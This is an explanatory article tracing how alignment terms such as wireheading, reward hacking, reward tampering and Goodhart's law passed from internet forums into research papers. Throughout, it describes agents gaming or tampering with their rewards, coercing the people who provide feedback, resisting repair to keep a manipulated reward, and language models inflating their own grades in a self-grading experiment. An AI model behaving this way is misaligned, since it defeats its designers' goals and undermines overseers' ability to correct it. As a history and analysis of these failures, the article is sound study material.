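# How AI alignment terms changed when research papers took them over from internet forums

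## Where the terms came from and how they reached research papers

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Much of its vocabulary is older than the research. From about 2000, people on mailing lists, blogs and wikis argued over how a very capable AI could go wrong, and they coined or borrowed terms such as wireheading, low impact and optimization daemon. Machine-learning researchers later wrote about several of these ideas under other names, including reward hacking, side effects and mesa-optimizer. Forum writers had themselves borrowed wireheading and Goodhart's law from older literature.

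*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, brought several of the ideas from internet forums into the research literature. The old and new terms both depend on a few simpler concepts.

### Reinforcement learning, reward functions, proxies and optimizers

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The designer has to specify how to score the task but doesn't have to explain how to do it.

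The reward function is the rule that gives the agent its score. In a video game, the score can be the points on the screen. For a cleaning robot, it might be minus one for every mess the camera detects. A designer can write the rule by hand, or train a second model to predict how a person would rate the agent's behavior and use the predictions as the reward. Either way, training raises the score, and the designer's wishes affect training only as far as the rule captures them.

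A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an office cleaner whose real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That inspection takes too long to repeat after every attempt, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The two measures usually agree, but they differ when dirt is under the rug.

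An optimizer is any process that searches among options for one that scores high on some objective. Examples include a chess program that compares moves, the algorithm that adjusts a neural network during training and, more loosely, natural selection. "Optimization pressure" means how hard the process searches. When the objective is a proxy for the designer's real goal, a weak search tends to find the ordinary solutions the designer expected, while a strong one also finds unusual solutions that score high on the proxy but don't achieve the goal.

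### The mailing list, the forums and the wiki

SL4, a mailing list whose name stands for "Shock Level Four", is the oldest of the places where these ideas took shape. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000 and gives its subjects as transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks. In *My recollection of how this all got started*, an early member remembers it as an offshoot of an older list called extropians. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had complained on extropians that most people could not think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they knew. He started a separate list for the most shocking material, where the main topic was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. Outsiders got little help on the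 list, unlike in its chat room, which the people who ran SL4 advertised as "sometimes newbie-friendly". By 2011 one subscriber was proposing to close the list, and others were worrying about how to keep its archive online.

The discussion had moved to blogs by then. The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky among its contributors. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog that he seeded with his own Overcoming Bias posts, and the LessWrong Wiki launched on 12 March 2009. After a period of low activity around 2016, the site returned as LessWrong 2.0, which entered open beta on 20 September 2017.

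Arbital was Yudkowsky's attempt at a better Wikipedia. The programmer Alexei Andreev began building it with him in early 2015, and AI safety was the subject they most wanted to explain. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), the project had trouble finding users and ended after it spent its $300,000 in seed money. Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words for the site, mostly on alignment, according to the LessWrong team's *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Work on the site stopped in 2017, and in its last years the pages loaded slowly or not at all, although a mirror stayed up. The LessWrong team moved the public pages to their own site in February 2025.

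Paul Christiano, a researcher at Berkeley when "Concrete Problems" appeared, wrote about the same questions on his Medium blog, AI Control, which the paper's reference list dates to 2015. He described its contents there as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems" and acknowledged a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Arbital carried copies of about forty of its essays, so the blog and the wiki shared some readers.

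Sometime between 2016 and 2018, Christiano renamed the blog AI Alignment. Unlike most of the terms here, that phrase came to the forums from academia. A LessWrong discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Rob Bensinger picked it up from Russell, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano was using it in 2016.

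The Alignment Forum, the youngest venue, replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site MIRI had built for technical discussion. *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the beta version to 10 July 2018, and the full launch came on 29 October 2018. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that every post there also appears on LessWrong and that members can promote LessWrong posts and comments to the Alignment Forum. He wanted established researchers to have room for specialist discussion while newcomers could still watch, comment and get noticed. The forum opened more than two years after "Concrete Problems", so it cannot have supplied the vocabulary of 2016, but it matters for the terms that changed later.

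### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists the paper as a landmark of 2016.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the word "accidents" for unintended, harmful behavior that arises from poor design. It aimed to persuade machine-learning researchers that such accidents were ordinary technical problems, ready for experiments. The paper said that public discussion had mostly highlighted extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, and cited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It argued that accidents can be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to needlessly speculative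 discussions that "lack precision", a criticism for which it cited Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence. Olah made a similar criticism in the public announcement of 22 June, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), where he called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

The complaint in both texts is about what makes a discussion useful, and neither argues that the extreme scenarios are mistaken. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" even concludes that it is prudent to develop an approach to safety that stays relevant as systems become more powerful, though it says the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge.

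"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that goes wrong in a different way for each one.

| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores the rest of the environment | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Cover a mess with material it cannot see through |
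| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective costs too much to do often | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Trying things out does damage during learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | The situation differs from the one in training | Wash an office pet with soap, never having seen one |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional cleaning robot as its example and reports no experiments of its own. The robot and its job stay the same while the fault changes, which makes it easier to see that a broken vase and a hidden mess come from different mistakes. The stakes are also small, so a reader can picture a robot hiding a mess without first accepting any claims about superintelligence.

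An experimenter can work at that scale too. For oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes a standard exercise in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a simulated cart, but sees its reward in only a random 10% of episodes. A student could run this experiment and find out whether the agent still learns nearly as quickly as it does when it sees the reward in every episode.

The smaller scale makes the danger seem less serious, because somebody will notice the broken vase and fix the robot. Amodei and colleagues conceded that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that designers could correct it without too much harm. They expected worse from agents with more complicated reward functions and longer horizons, and they named three trends in that direction: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments,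 and more autonomy. Bostrom had started with such agents, but here readers have to extrapolate to them from an office robot.

The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" have different origins. "Concrete Problems" describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the five, and for distributional shift it could draw on a sizable literature in statistics, econometrics and machine learning. It reports less prior work on side effects and reward hacking, and describes its own aim there as "more exploratory". Those two problems have the clearest origins in forum discussions. The paper connects reward hacking to wireheading, and side effects to an informal discussion of "low impact agents". Scalable oversight draws partly on a blog. A footnote says that the paper's account of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time, "draws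 heavily on an informal essay" by one of the authors, and links to the AI Control blog.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers this background in a short paragraph near the end, labeled "Futurist Community". It describes a group of academics and nonprofits worried about the long-term implications of AI, and names two institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and MIRI. It credits MIRI with having studied some of the paper's own topics, including wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level". It also says these groups had not focused much on modern machine learning, and contrasts that with its own empirical work. The paragraph cites Bostrom's book, a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, and technical papers. The paper never names SL4, LessWrong or Arbital, where most of the arguing had taken place.

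A few lines later, the authors acknowledge that two of them had "written informally about safety in AI systems" and that those postings "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". The references point to a June 2015 post on Steinhardt's personal blog about long-term and short-term safety challenges, and to Christiano's blog, AI Control. The authors do not say which parts the postings inspired, except in the footnote on semi-supervised learning, and the reference to AI Control gives the address of the whole blog rather than a particular essay.

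The acknowledgements give further evidence of these ties. The Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work on the paper, as it had supported his blog. The people thanked for discussions include Jessica Taylor and Daniel Dewey, whose papers are cited a few pages earlier as work of the "Futurist Community". At least one of the people who brought these ideas from the internet into machine-learning research had therefore written some of the original material, so this was not just a case of researchers adapting ideas they had come across as outsiders.

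### What a new name can do to an idea

For each term there are three questions to ask about the change of name, and the answers need not agree.

A new term clarifies an idea if it separates things that the old word combined, or if it allows a test that could come out either way. The pole-balancing exercise is such a test. "A powerful AI should not do anything drastic" is a sensible wish, but it can't be run as a test.

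*Did it narrow the idea?* To answer this, one has to list the cases the old word covered and check which ones the new definition leaves out. Making an idea testable tends to narrow it, since the quickest way to do so is to drop the cases that no present system can exhibit. If those cases were the ones that first worried people, dropping them was a serious loss, even though the definition became more precise.

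A new term can cut an idea off from the earlier arguments, so that people who use the term never meet the old reasoning. Reference lists are the obvious evidence, but a citation doesn't always lead readers to a specific argument. Some link only to the front page of a blog. A change in vocabulary can also be enough to separate readers from the older work. Yudkowsky's Arbital page "Context disaster" deals with alignment properties that hold in training but may fail in deployment, when the system is much smarter. In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the team had to add that current terminology would call this "misgeneralization". Someone who knows only the newer term has no reason to search for the older one.

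A new name can also broaden an idea. Amodei and colleagues presented reward hacking as "a generalization of the wireheading problem", so from the start the term covered cases that "wireheading" had not. The broader term is progress if all these cases share a cause, but if they only look alike, people can end up using one word for several different problems and misunderstanding each other.

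## Wireheading and reward hacking

The idea of wireheading began with an experiment on rats. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into what later writers call the reward center of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats pressed it compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food.

The word "wireheading" came from science fiction. Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy" is about people who wire electrodes into their own pleasure centers, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) credits Niven with the term. It also mentions Spider Robinson's *Mindkiller*, a 1982 novel on the same theme. Both the story and the novel are older than SL4.

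*Creating Friendly AI* is a plan for building AI that benefits people, and its glossary applies the word "wirehead" to machines as well as brains. Yudkowsky defines a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. For example, if a system counts the goals it has achieved, a wirehead AI would try to raise the count instead of achieving more goals.

Yudkowsky could point to a real case, Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and gave each one a worth of up to 999. One of its first rules rose almost to the top, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, so they could also have reached any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the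 code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify. Yudkowsky thought such protection would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long run.

But he wrote about wireheading mostly to argue that an AI need not do it. People had objected that a system must eventually value the counter that registers its success more than the success itself. He answered that, by the same logic, the system should then value its belief about the counter more than the counter, and so on without end. His more important reply was that an AI chooses between futures before they arrive and rates them by the goals it has now. If those goals concern the world, the AI reacts with "Uh oh" when it imagines a future in which the counter is enormous but nothing has been achieved, and it gives that future a low rating.

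That reply works only for an AI whose goals concern the world. A pure reward maximizer's only goal is the signal. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky saw this too. He had argued that AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent with unlimited computing power, would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Dixon-Luinenburg's revision of the entry (2020) cites a message in the SL4 archive, apparently from January 2005.

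### Why a reward maximizer uses the delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* modeled wireheading with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. The model divides the world into an inner environment, which contains the task, and the box, which every observation passes through. Each of the agent's actions has one part that acts on the inner environment and another that is a program for the box to run. The initial program passes observations along unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that always outputs the same observation whatever happens in the inner environment.

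Their reinforcement-learning agent follows the design of AIXI. It picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Each reward lies between 0 and 1 and reaches the agent as part of what it observes. The agent isn't certain there is a box. It gives the box a probability of *p*, and it expects an average reward of *r* from working honestly in a world with a box.

Suppose the agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. The agent gets 1 if the box exists, and we can count the attempt as worth nothing if it doesn't, so using the box is worth at least *p*.

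If the agent works honestly instead, it gets *r* when the box exists and at most 1, the maximum reward, when it doesn't. Honest work is therefore worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*).

The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once *p* is greater than *pr* + 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work switches to the box once it is two-thirds sure of it. An agent that expects 0.9 switches at about 91%, and one that expects almost nothing switches at a little over half. Every assumption in this calculation favors honest work, so the real thresholds would be lower. The calculation ignores the designer's purpose and counts the inner environment only for the reward it provides, which is less than the box gives.

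Ring and Orseau also consider three other agents with access to the same box. One seeks a fixed goal but judges from its observations whether it has reached that goal, so it programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Another gets its utility from predicting its inputs correctly, so it makes the box produce something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone, because it would learn nothing about the inner environment from inputs it wrote itself.

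An agent that has used the box to fix its own reward at 1 has nothing more to gain, but it can still lose that reward, so it is not necessarily harmless. Ring and Orseau showed this by letting the environment read and write the agent's code. The remaining threat is that something changes the agent into a different program that no longer uses the box that way. A person who comes to repair the agent would be such a threat. In a simplified case, they argue that the optimal reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. For the goal-seeking agent, they mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach a safe place to use the box.

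Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and no computer could run their ideal agents. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to think the delusion box probably exists. A trained system that never encountered anything like a delusion box would have no chance to learn to use it.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considered the box a precise analogy to the rats because in both cases an action raises the reward without achieving anything the reward was meant to encourage. He proposed defining the agent's utility function over its model of the world instead of its inputs. His evidence was partly introspective. He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that, as an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.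 This restates Yudkowsky's 2001 reply in new terms. The approach requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard pointed out that an agent without one would fail in much simpler ways, such as picking up a pistol to dry its hair.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was less confident. In a journal survey accepted the same year, he noted that many people expected self-improving machines to choose not to wirehead, but he concluded that the problem remained unsolved above a certain level of capacity. By then, researchers had produced a small literature on wireheading and still used the old name.

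### How "Concrete Problems" widened the idea

Amodei and colleagues cite five works where they use the word "wireheading". These include Ring and Orseau's paper, a 2016 paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on avoiding wireheading, and Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011). Dewey argued that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is reward, and proposed agents that learn what to value from evidence.

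"Concrete Problems" presented reward hacking as a generalization of all this and kept wireheading as one of six sources of the larger problem.

| Source | Why reward and purpose come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The agent's senses show only part of the result | A cleaning robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, and closes its eyes |
| Complicated systems | More code and more strategies mean more exploitable bugs | A buffer overflow in the reward code yields an extremely high score |
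| Abstract rewards | A learned model has to judge a concept such as "clean" | An unusual input fools the model into a high score |
| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking the goal under strong optimization | A robot scored on its use of cleaning supplies pours bleach down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the objective reinforces itself | Popular ads get larger type, which makes them more popular |
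| Environmental embedding | The machinery that computes the reward is part of the world | A board-game player tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

Environmental embedding is the only case in which Amodei and colleagues say the failure is often called "wireheading". They also single it out as particularly difficult to avoid. If a person helps decide the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

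"Reward hacking" therefore covered behavior that "wireheading" had not. An ad system that keeps enlarging the type of its most popular ads does not take control of its reward signal, and neither Niven nor Ring and Orseau wrote about anything like it. The supporting examples also include a circuit that an evolutionary algorithm was meant to develop into a timekeeper, but which became a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

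Amodei and colleagues grouped such different things together because they thought the mistakes came from general causes, so research on those causes could help many designers at once. A skeptic could instead treat each case as one designer's mistake, to be fixed by writing a better objective next time. Their argument gives a good reason to study the causes, but it does not show that the six have much in common. The ten remedies the paper suggests are some evidence that they don't. Careful engineering might catch the buffer overflow. Training the reward function in advance and then freezing it helps where the agent could otherwise influence it, as in feedback loops and embedding. A cap on the reward rules out some extreme strategies, but Amodei and colleagues concede that it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes.

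"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment for reward hacking, the broader term, that tested for wireheading, the narrower one. It was a more realistic version of the delusion box, an older thought experiment in which an agent distorts its own perceptions to get reward. The paper suggested building simulated worlds in which a delusion box arises naturally, for example by letting an agent bend the light around it.

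### Closed eyes and altered sensors

A cleaning robot illustrates the distinctions that were lost when one term covered everything. The robot is in a room with five messes and gets −1 for each mess its camera detects. A robot that works as intended cleans up all five, which raises its score from −5 to 0.

A robot that covers its camera also scores 0. The reward function works as written, since it counts the messes in the camera image and the image shows none. The designer chose a poor measure and can look for a better one. She might subtract points whenever the camera goes dark, mount a second camera on the wall, or ask someone to inspect the floor.

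If the robot can reach the circuit that holds its score, it can write in a million. Penalties for a dark camera no longer help, and neither does an inspection whose result goes into the same circuit. Amodei and colleagues note that some sequences of actions physically replace the objective function. The designer has to keep the robot away from the circuit or build a robot that would not choose to alter it, because the robot could replace an improved function too.

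"Concrete Problems" classes a robot closing its eyes as a problem of partially observed goals, separate from wireheading. But such a robot alters its inputs before receiving them, which is how Ring and Orseau define the use of a delusion box. The 2016 paper therefore placed wireheading inside a wider category and also narrowed the term to tampering with the machinery that produces the score. This change in meaning complicates later writing on the subject.

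### From corrupt rewards to gaming and tampering

The 2016 paper by Everitt and Hutter had written the delusion box as a formula. In each state *s* of the world there is a true reward, which the agent does not see directly. A "self-delusion function" *d* turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward = *d*ₛ(true reward).

When there is no delusion, *d* leaves the reward unchanged. In 2017 Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues kept this structure but renamed the function *C*, for corruption. The observed reward in a state is *C*ₛ applied to the true reward there. The neutral name could also cover errors that no agent had caused, such as those from a faulty sensor.

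In the office example, the formula gives a true reward of −5 in both bad cases, but the robot observes 0 with its eyes closed and a million with an altered circuit. The corrupt-reward model makes the broad idea precise by defining the problem as a difference between the true and observed rewards. Researchers can then ask what an agent can learn when it sees only the corrupted reward. But a mistake in the reward function, a blocked camera and a rewired circuit are all values of *C*, so the model doesn't show how the rewards came to differ and still doesn't distinguish between the two robots.

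Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes its reward, from reward tampering, in which it modifies that process. They credit the distinction to two earlier papers by Jan Leike and colleagues, from 2017 and 2018. They explain that an agent that tampers changes its objective to match the world, instead of changing the world to match its objective as an agent normally would.

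In their running example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area on a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. If the agent could change the minus sign to a plus, it would earn reward for rocks without having learned anything new about diamonds.

They divide tampering further, by the thing the agent interferes with:

- In reward function tampering it changes the rule, for example by hacking the program that determines the reward.
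- In feedback tampering it interferes with the person whose judgments train the reward function, by stopping the feedback or by manipulating the person who gives it.
- In "RF-input tampering" (RF for reward function) it leaves the rule alone and falsifies what goes into it. Their example is an agent that glues a picture in front of its camera.

Everitt and Hutter analyze each kind with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's decisions through the things they affect to the reward. An agent has an incentive to tamper with anything on a path from one of its actions to the reward, unless that path only gives the agent better information for a later decision. A solution is a design change that removes the path creating the incentive. They don't expect locks or encryption to hold against agents of unlimited ability, so they look for designs in which tampering doesn't benefit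 the agent.

The distinction between gaming and tampering is useful because fixing the first can make the second possible. If an agent exploits a flawed reward function, the user can keep correcting the function through feedback. But the agent's reward then depends on that feedback, which gives the agent a reason to influence the user. Someone who had only the term "reward hacking" might well describe both problems as a single one that returned after a failed fix.

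To address tampering with the reward function, Everitt and Hutter describe agents that judge future outcomes by their current reward function, and so gain nothing from a more generous one later. Yudkowsky had proposed the same approach in 2001 and Hibbard in 2013. "Concrete Problems" listed it as "model lookahead" and compared it to the way people who would enjoy an addictive drug still do not want to become addicts. The argument persisted through each change of vocabulary. Everitt and Hutter's keywords include both "wireheading" and "delusion box", which help readers trace it to earlier work.

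### What forum writers did with the old word

Three months later, Stuart Armstrong tried to keep the older term "wireheading" in use. *Defining AI wireheading* (Armstrong, 2019) imagines an AI that controls the weather and is rewarded for raising air pressure. Armstrong says the AI is clearly wireheading if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who set the reward, takes over the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If it instead fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really does rise and the result is a disaster, but he doesn't think the AI has wireheaded.

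He argues that the difference is one of size. An agent wireheads when, instead of pursuing its goal, it "manipulates some narrow measurement channel that is intended to measure" that goal, and a barometer is tiny compared with the atmosphere. Under this definition, wireheading depends on what the designer wanted, so an AI meant only to maximize a score can't wirehead by maximizing it. The definition also allows borderline cases. If the domes grew and merged until one covered the planet, at some point the AI would have stopped wireheading and started doing its job. One reader replied that such cases would not arise in practice, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

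Armstrong also used his definition to exclude some cases of optimizing a proxy, such as schools that teach to the test. These schools drill students, which is roughly what schools do anyway. In the video game CoastRunners, an AI player steered its boat in circles and hit the same targets again and again instead of finishing the race. Armstrong thought this was probably not wireheading either, because the game offers little to do and hitting targets is a large part of it.

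The first person to reply to the post had "moved away from the wireheading terminology recently". The commenter proposed reward hacking as the top category, with gaming and tampering below it, and restated Armstrong's definition as "tampering with goal measurement". The comment follows the introduction of Everitt and Hutter almost phrase for phrase, so Everitt very likely wrote it. The commenter changed terms because a reader can tell what "reward function tampering" means without looking up a definition.

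Another commenter doubted that any of these distinctions had a purpose, arguing that the remedy is always a reward function that matches the real goal, or several that are hard to abuse at the same time. Someone replied that different failures may need different remedies. The altered circuit supports this reply, because even a perfect reward function doesn't help if the robot can overwrite the result.

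A later forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, links to the 2019 paper and proposes distinguishing four behaviors. It reserves "wireheading" for an agent that tampers directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. It gives separate names to changing the reward function and falsifying its inputs. The fourth behavior is specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in the real world in a way the designers did not intend. The post describes specification gaming as "caring about the real world in the wrong way" and the other three as ways of not caring about it.

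In the comments under it, readers returned to Yudkowsky's old reply. One wanted to group the three together, arguing that an AI that rates its plans by its current values would reject all of them. For example, a robot that values a clean floor would see that breaking its camera leaves the trash where it is. Another reader objected that this depends on what the current values are, because training might have given the robot values that rate tampering highly, and judging plans by those values would not prevent it.

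The table applies the four sets of terms to the same cases. Some entries are inferences from the definitions, because few of the writers discuss every case.

| What the agent does | Amodei and colleagues | Everitt and Hutter | Armstrong | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for points instead of racing | Reward hacking | Reward gaming | Probably not wireheading | Specification gaming |
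| Blocks its own camera | Reward hacking, from partially observed goals | RF-input tampering | Wireheading | Input tampering |
| Rewrites its reward function | Wireheading | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Reward function tampering |
| Overwrites the reward signal | Wireheading | Reward tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |

Researchers generally distinguish a boat that circles to collect points from an agent that overwrites its own reward signal. They disagree about how to classify an agent that blocks its camera, which is the case most likely to come up with a real robot.

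### A wireheading experiment with language models

Researchers still use the older term "wireheading". Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat it as a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is measured. They studied language models because developers increasingly let models grade their own work during training, which could let a model influence its own reward.

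They begin with a short proof that an agent does better by manipulating its reward than by acting honestly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a manipulating action that always yields 1 is available in every state. Honest actions yield at most *r* < 1 on average. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step, so an agent that always manipulates collects 1/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that takes one honest action and then does the best it can collects at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulation therefore yields at least 1 − *r* more, whatever the value of γ. This is close to the delusion-box argument, but it assumes that the agent can manipulate its reward, whereas the existence of a delusion box was in doubt.

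Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. After every round, the training algorithm compared the model's score with a running average of its earlier scores and adjusted the model accordingly.

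In the control condition, the reward came from an outside check of the model's answer. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer between 0 and 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. "Honest" and "Selfgrade" used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward, not from the act of grading.

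On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, meaning the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries under Selfgrade, compared with about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suspect that a vague task makes the certain reward of a high grade more attractive early in training. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right.

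In the Honest condition, where the grade earned nothing, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, but close to zero or negative on the other two tasks. Control over the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation on summaries, the largest of these numbers. Africa and Ting call the rest overconfidence. Part of it may come from scoring the summaries with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so even a fair grade could look inflated.

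It is not very surprising that the models inflated their grades, since the experimenters rewarded them for it and the proof shows that doing so is the best policy. The experiment also shows that models of modest size learn this policy within 500 rounds of ordinary training. Africa and Ting acknowledge that inflating a grade is a structurally simple form of manipulation, and that larger models might resist it or do it more subtly.

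It is also debatable whether this was wireheading. The experimenters had made the grade the reward, and the models wrote down high grades without breaking into anything or changing how the reward was determined. By the test that Everitt and Hutter proposed, that looks more like gaming a badly chosen reward function than tampering with it. Africa and Ting instead classify it by the remedy. They argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the task, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent has no control over its reward signal. In their experiment, grade inflation fell when the model's grade no longer counted toward its reward, even though the definition of a good summary stayed the same.

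## Goodhart's law and specification gaming

"Concrete Problems" listed Goodhart's law as one of its six sources of reward hacking. Like wireheading, the law came to the forums from outside. It began as a remark about central banks by the British economist Charles Goodhart.

In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Economists measure that amount in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short account reposted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures the banks had chosen. In 1975 he told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse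 once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, in a talk that Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* describes as a comparatively dry piece of econometrics. Social scientists took it more seriously than he had expected. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell had reached the same idea independently before Goodhart.

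Forum writers then reworded the law again. The Alignment Forum's *Goodhart's Law* entry states that a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes "the target of optimization pressure". Its example is a Soviet factory that made many tiny, useless shoes because the state graded it on how many it produced.

Goodhart attributed the breakdown to people, who change their behavior to meet a target, and to authorities, who may overlook the manipulation because they want to show success. The newer term, "optimization pressure", describes a cause that does not depend on people. Optimization pressure also comes in degrees, so researchers can ask how much of it a proxy can take before it fails.

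### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, thought people were using the law's name for several different failures. He described four of them in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a LessWrong post that the EA Forum dates to 30 December 2017. In 2018, he and David Manheim turned the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which uses "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The paper kept the names of all four mechanisms, so this vocabulary moved from the forum into research almost unchanged.

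Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A proxy never matches the goal exactly, so anyone who selects for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the two. Garrabrant writes the goal as *V*, the proxy as *U* and the noise as *X*:

*U* = *V* + *X*.

An option with a very high *U* probably has a high *V*, but probably also a high *X*. Height helps in basketball, for example, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gives as 6′3″.

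The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a company tests 100 job applicants. Their true ability averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. The test adds a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 6. Ability and error are independent and normally distributed. Their variances therefore add, so the scores have a variance of 64 + 36 = 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

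On average, the highest of 100 such scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top scorer gets about 75. Ability accounts for 64 of the 100 units of variance. Of every point by which a score beats the average, 0.64 therefore reflects ability and 0.36 reflects luck:

expected *V* = 50 + 0.64 × (*U* − 50).

For a score of 75 this gives 66, so the company should expect its new employee's ability to be 9 points below the test score. The company also tends to miss the best applicant, whose ability would average about 70.

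With 10,000 applicants, the top score rises to about 89 and the winner's expected ability to about 75. The shortfall grows from 9 points to 14, but the company still hires someone better. This is why Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four types, even though it is the hardest to avoid. If noise is the only problem, he advises choosing the top scorer anyway. A second test with independent errors would give an unbiased estimate of the winner's ability, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on data left out of its training.

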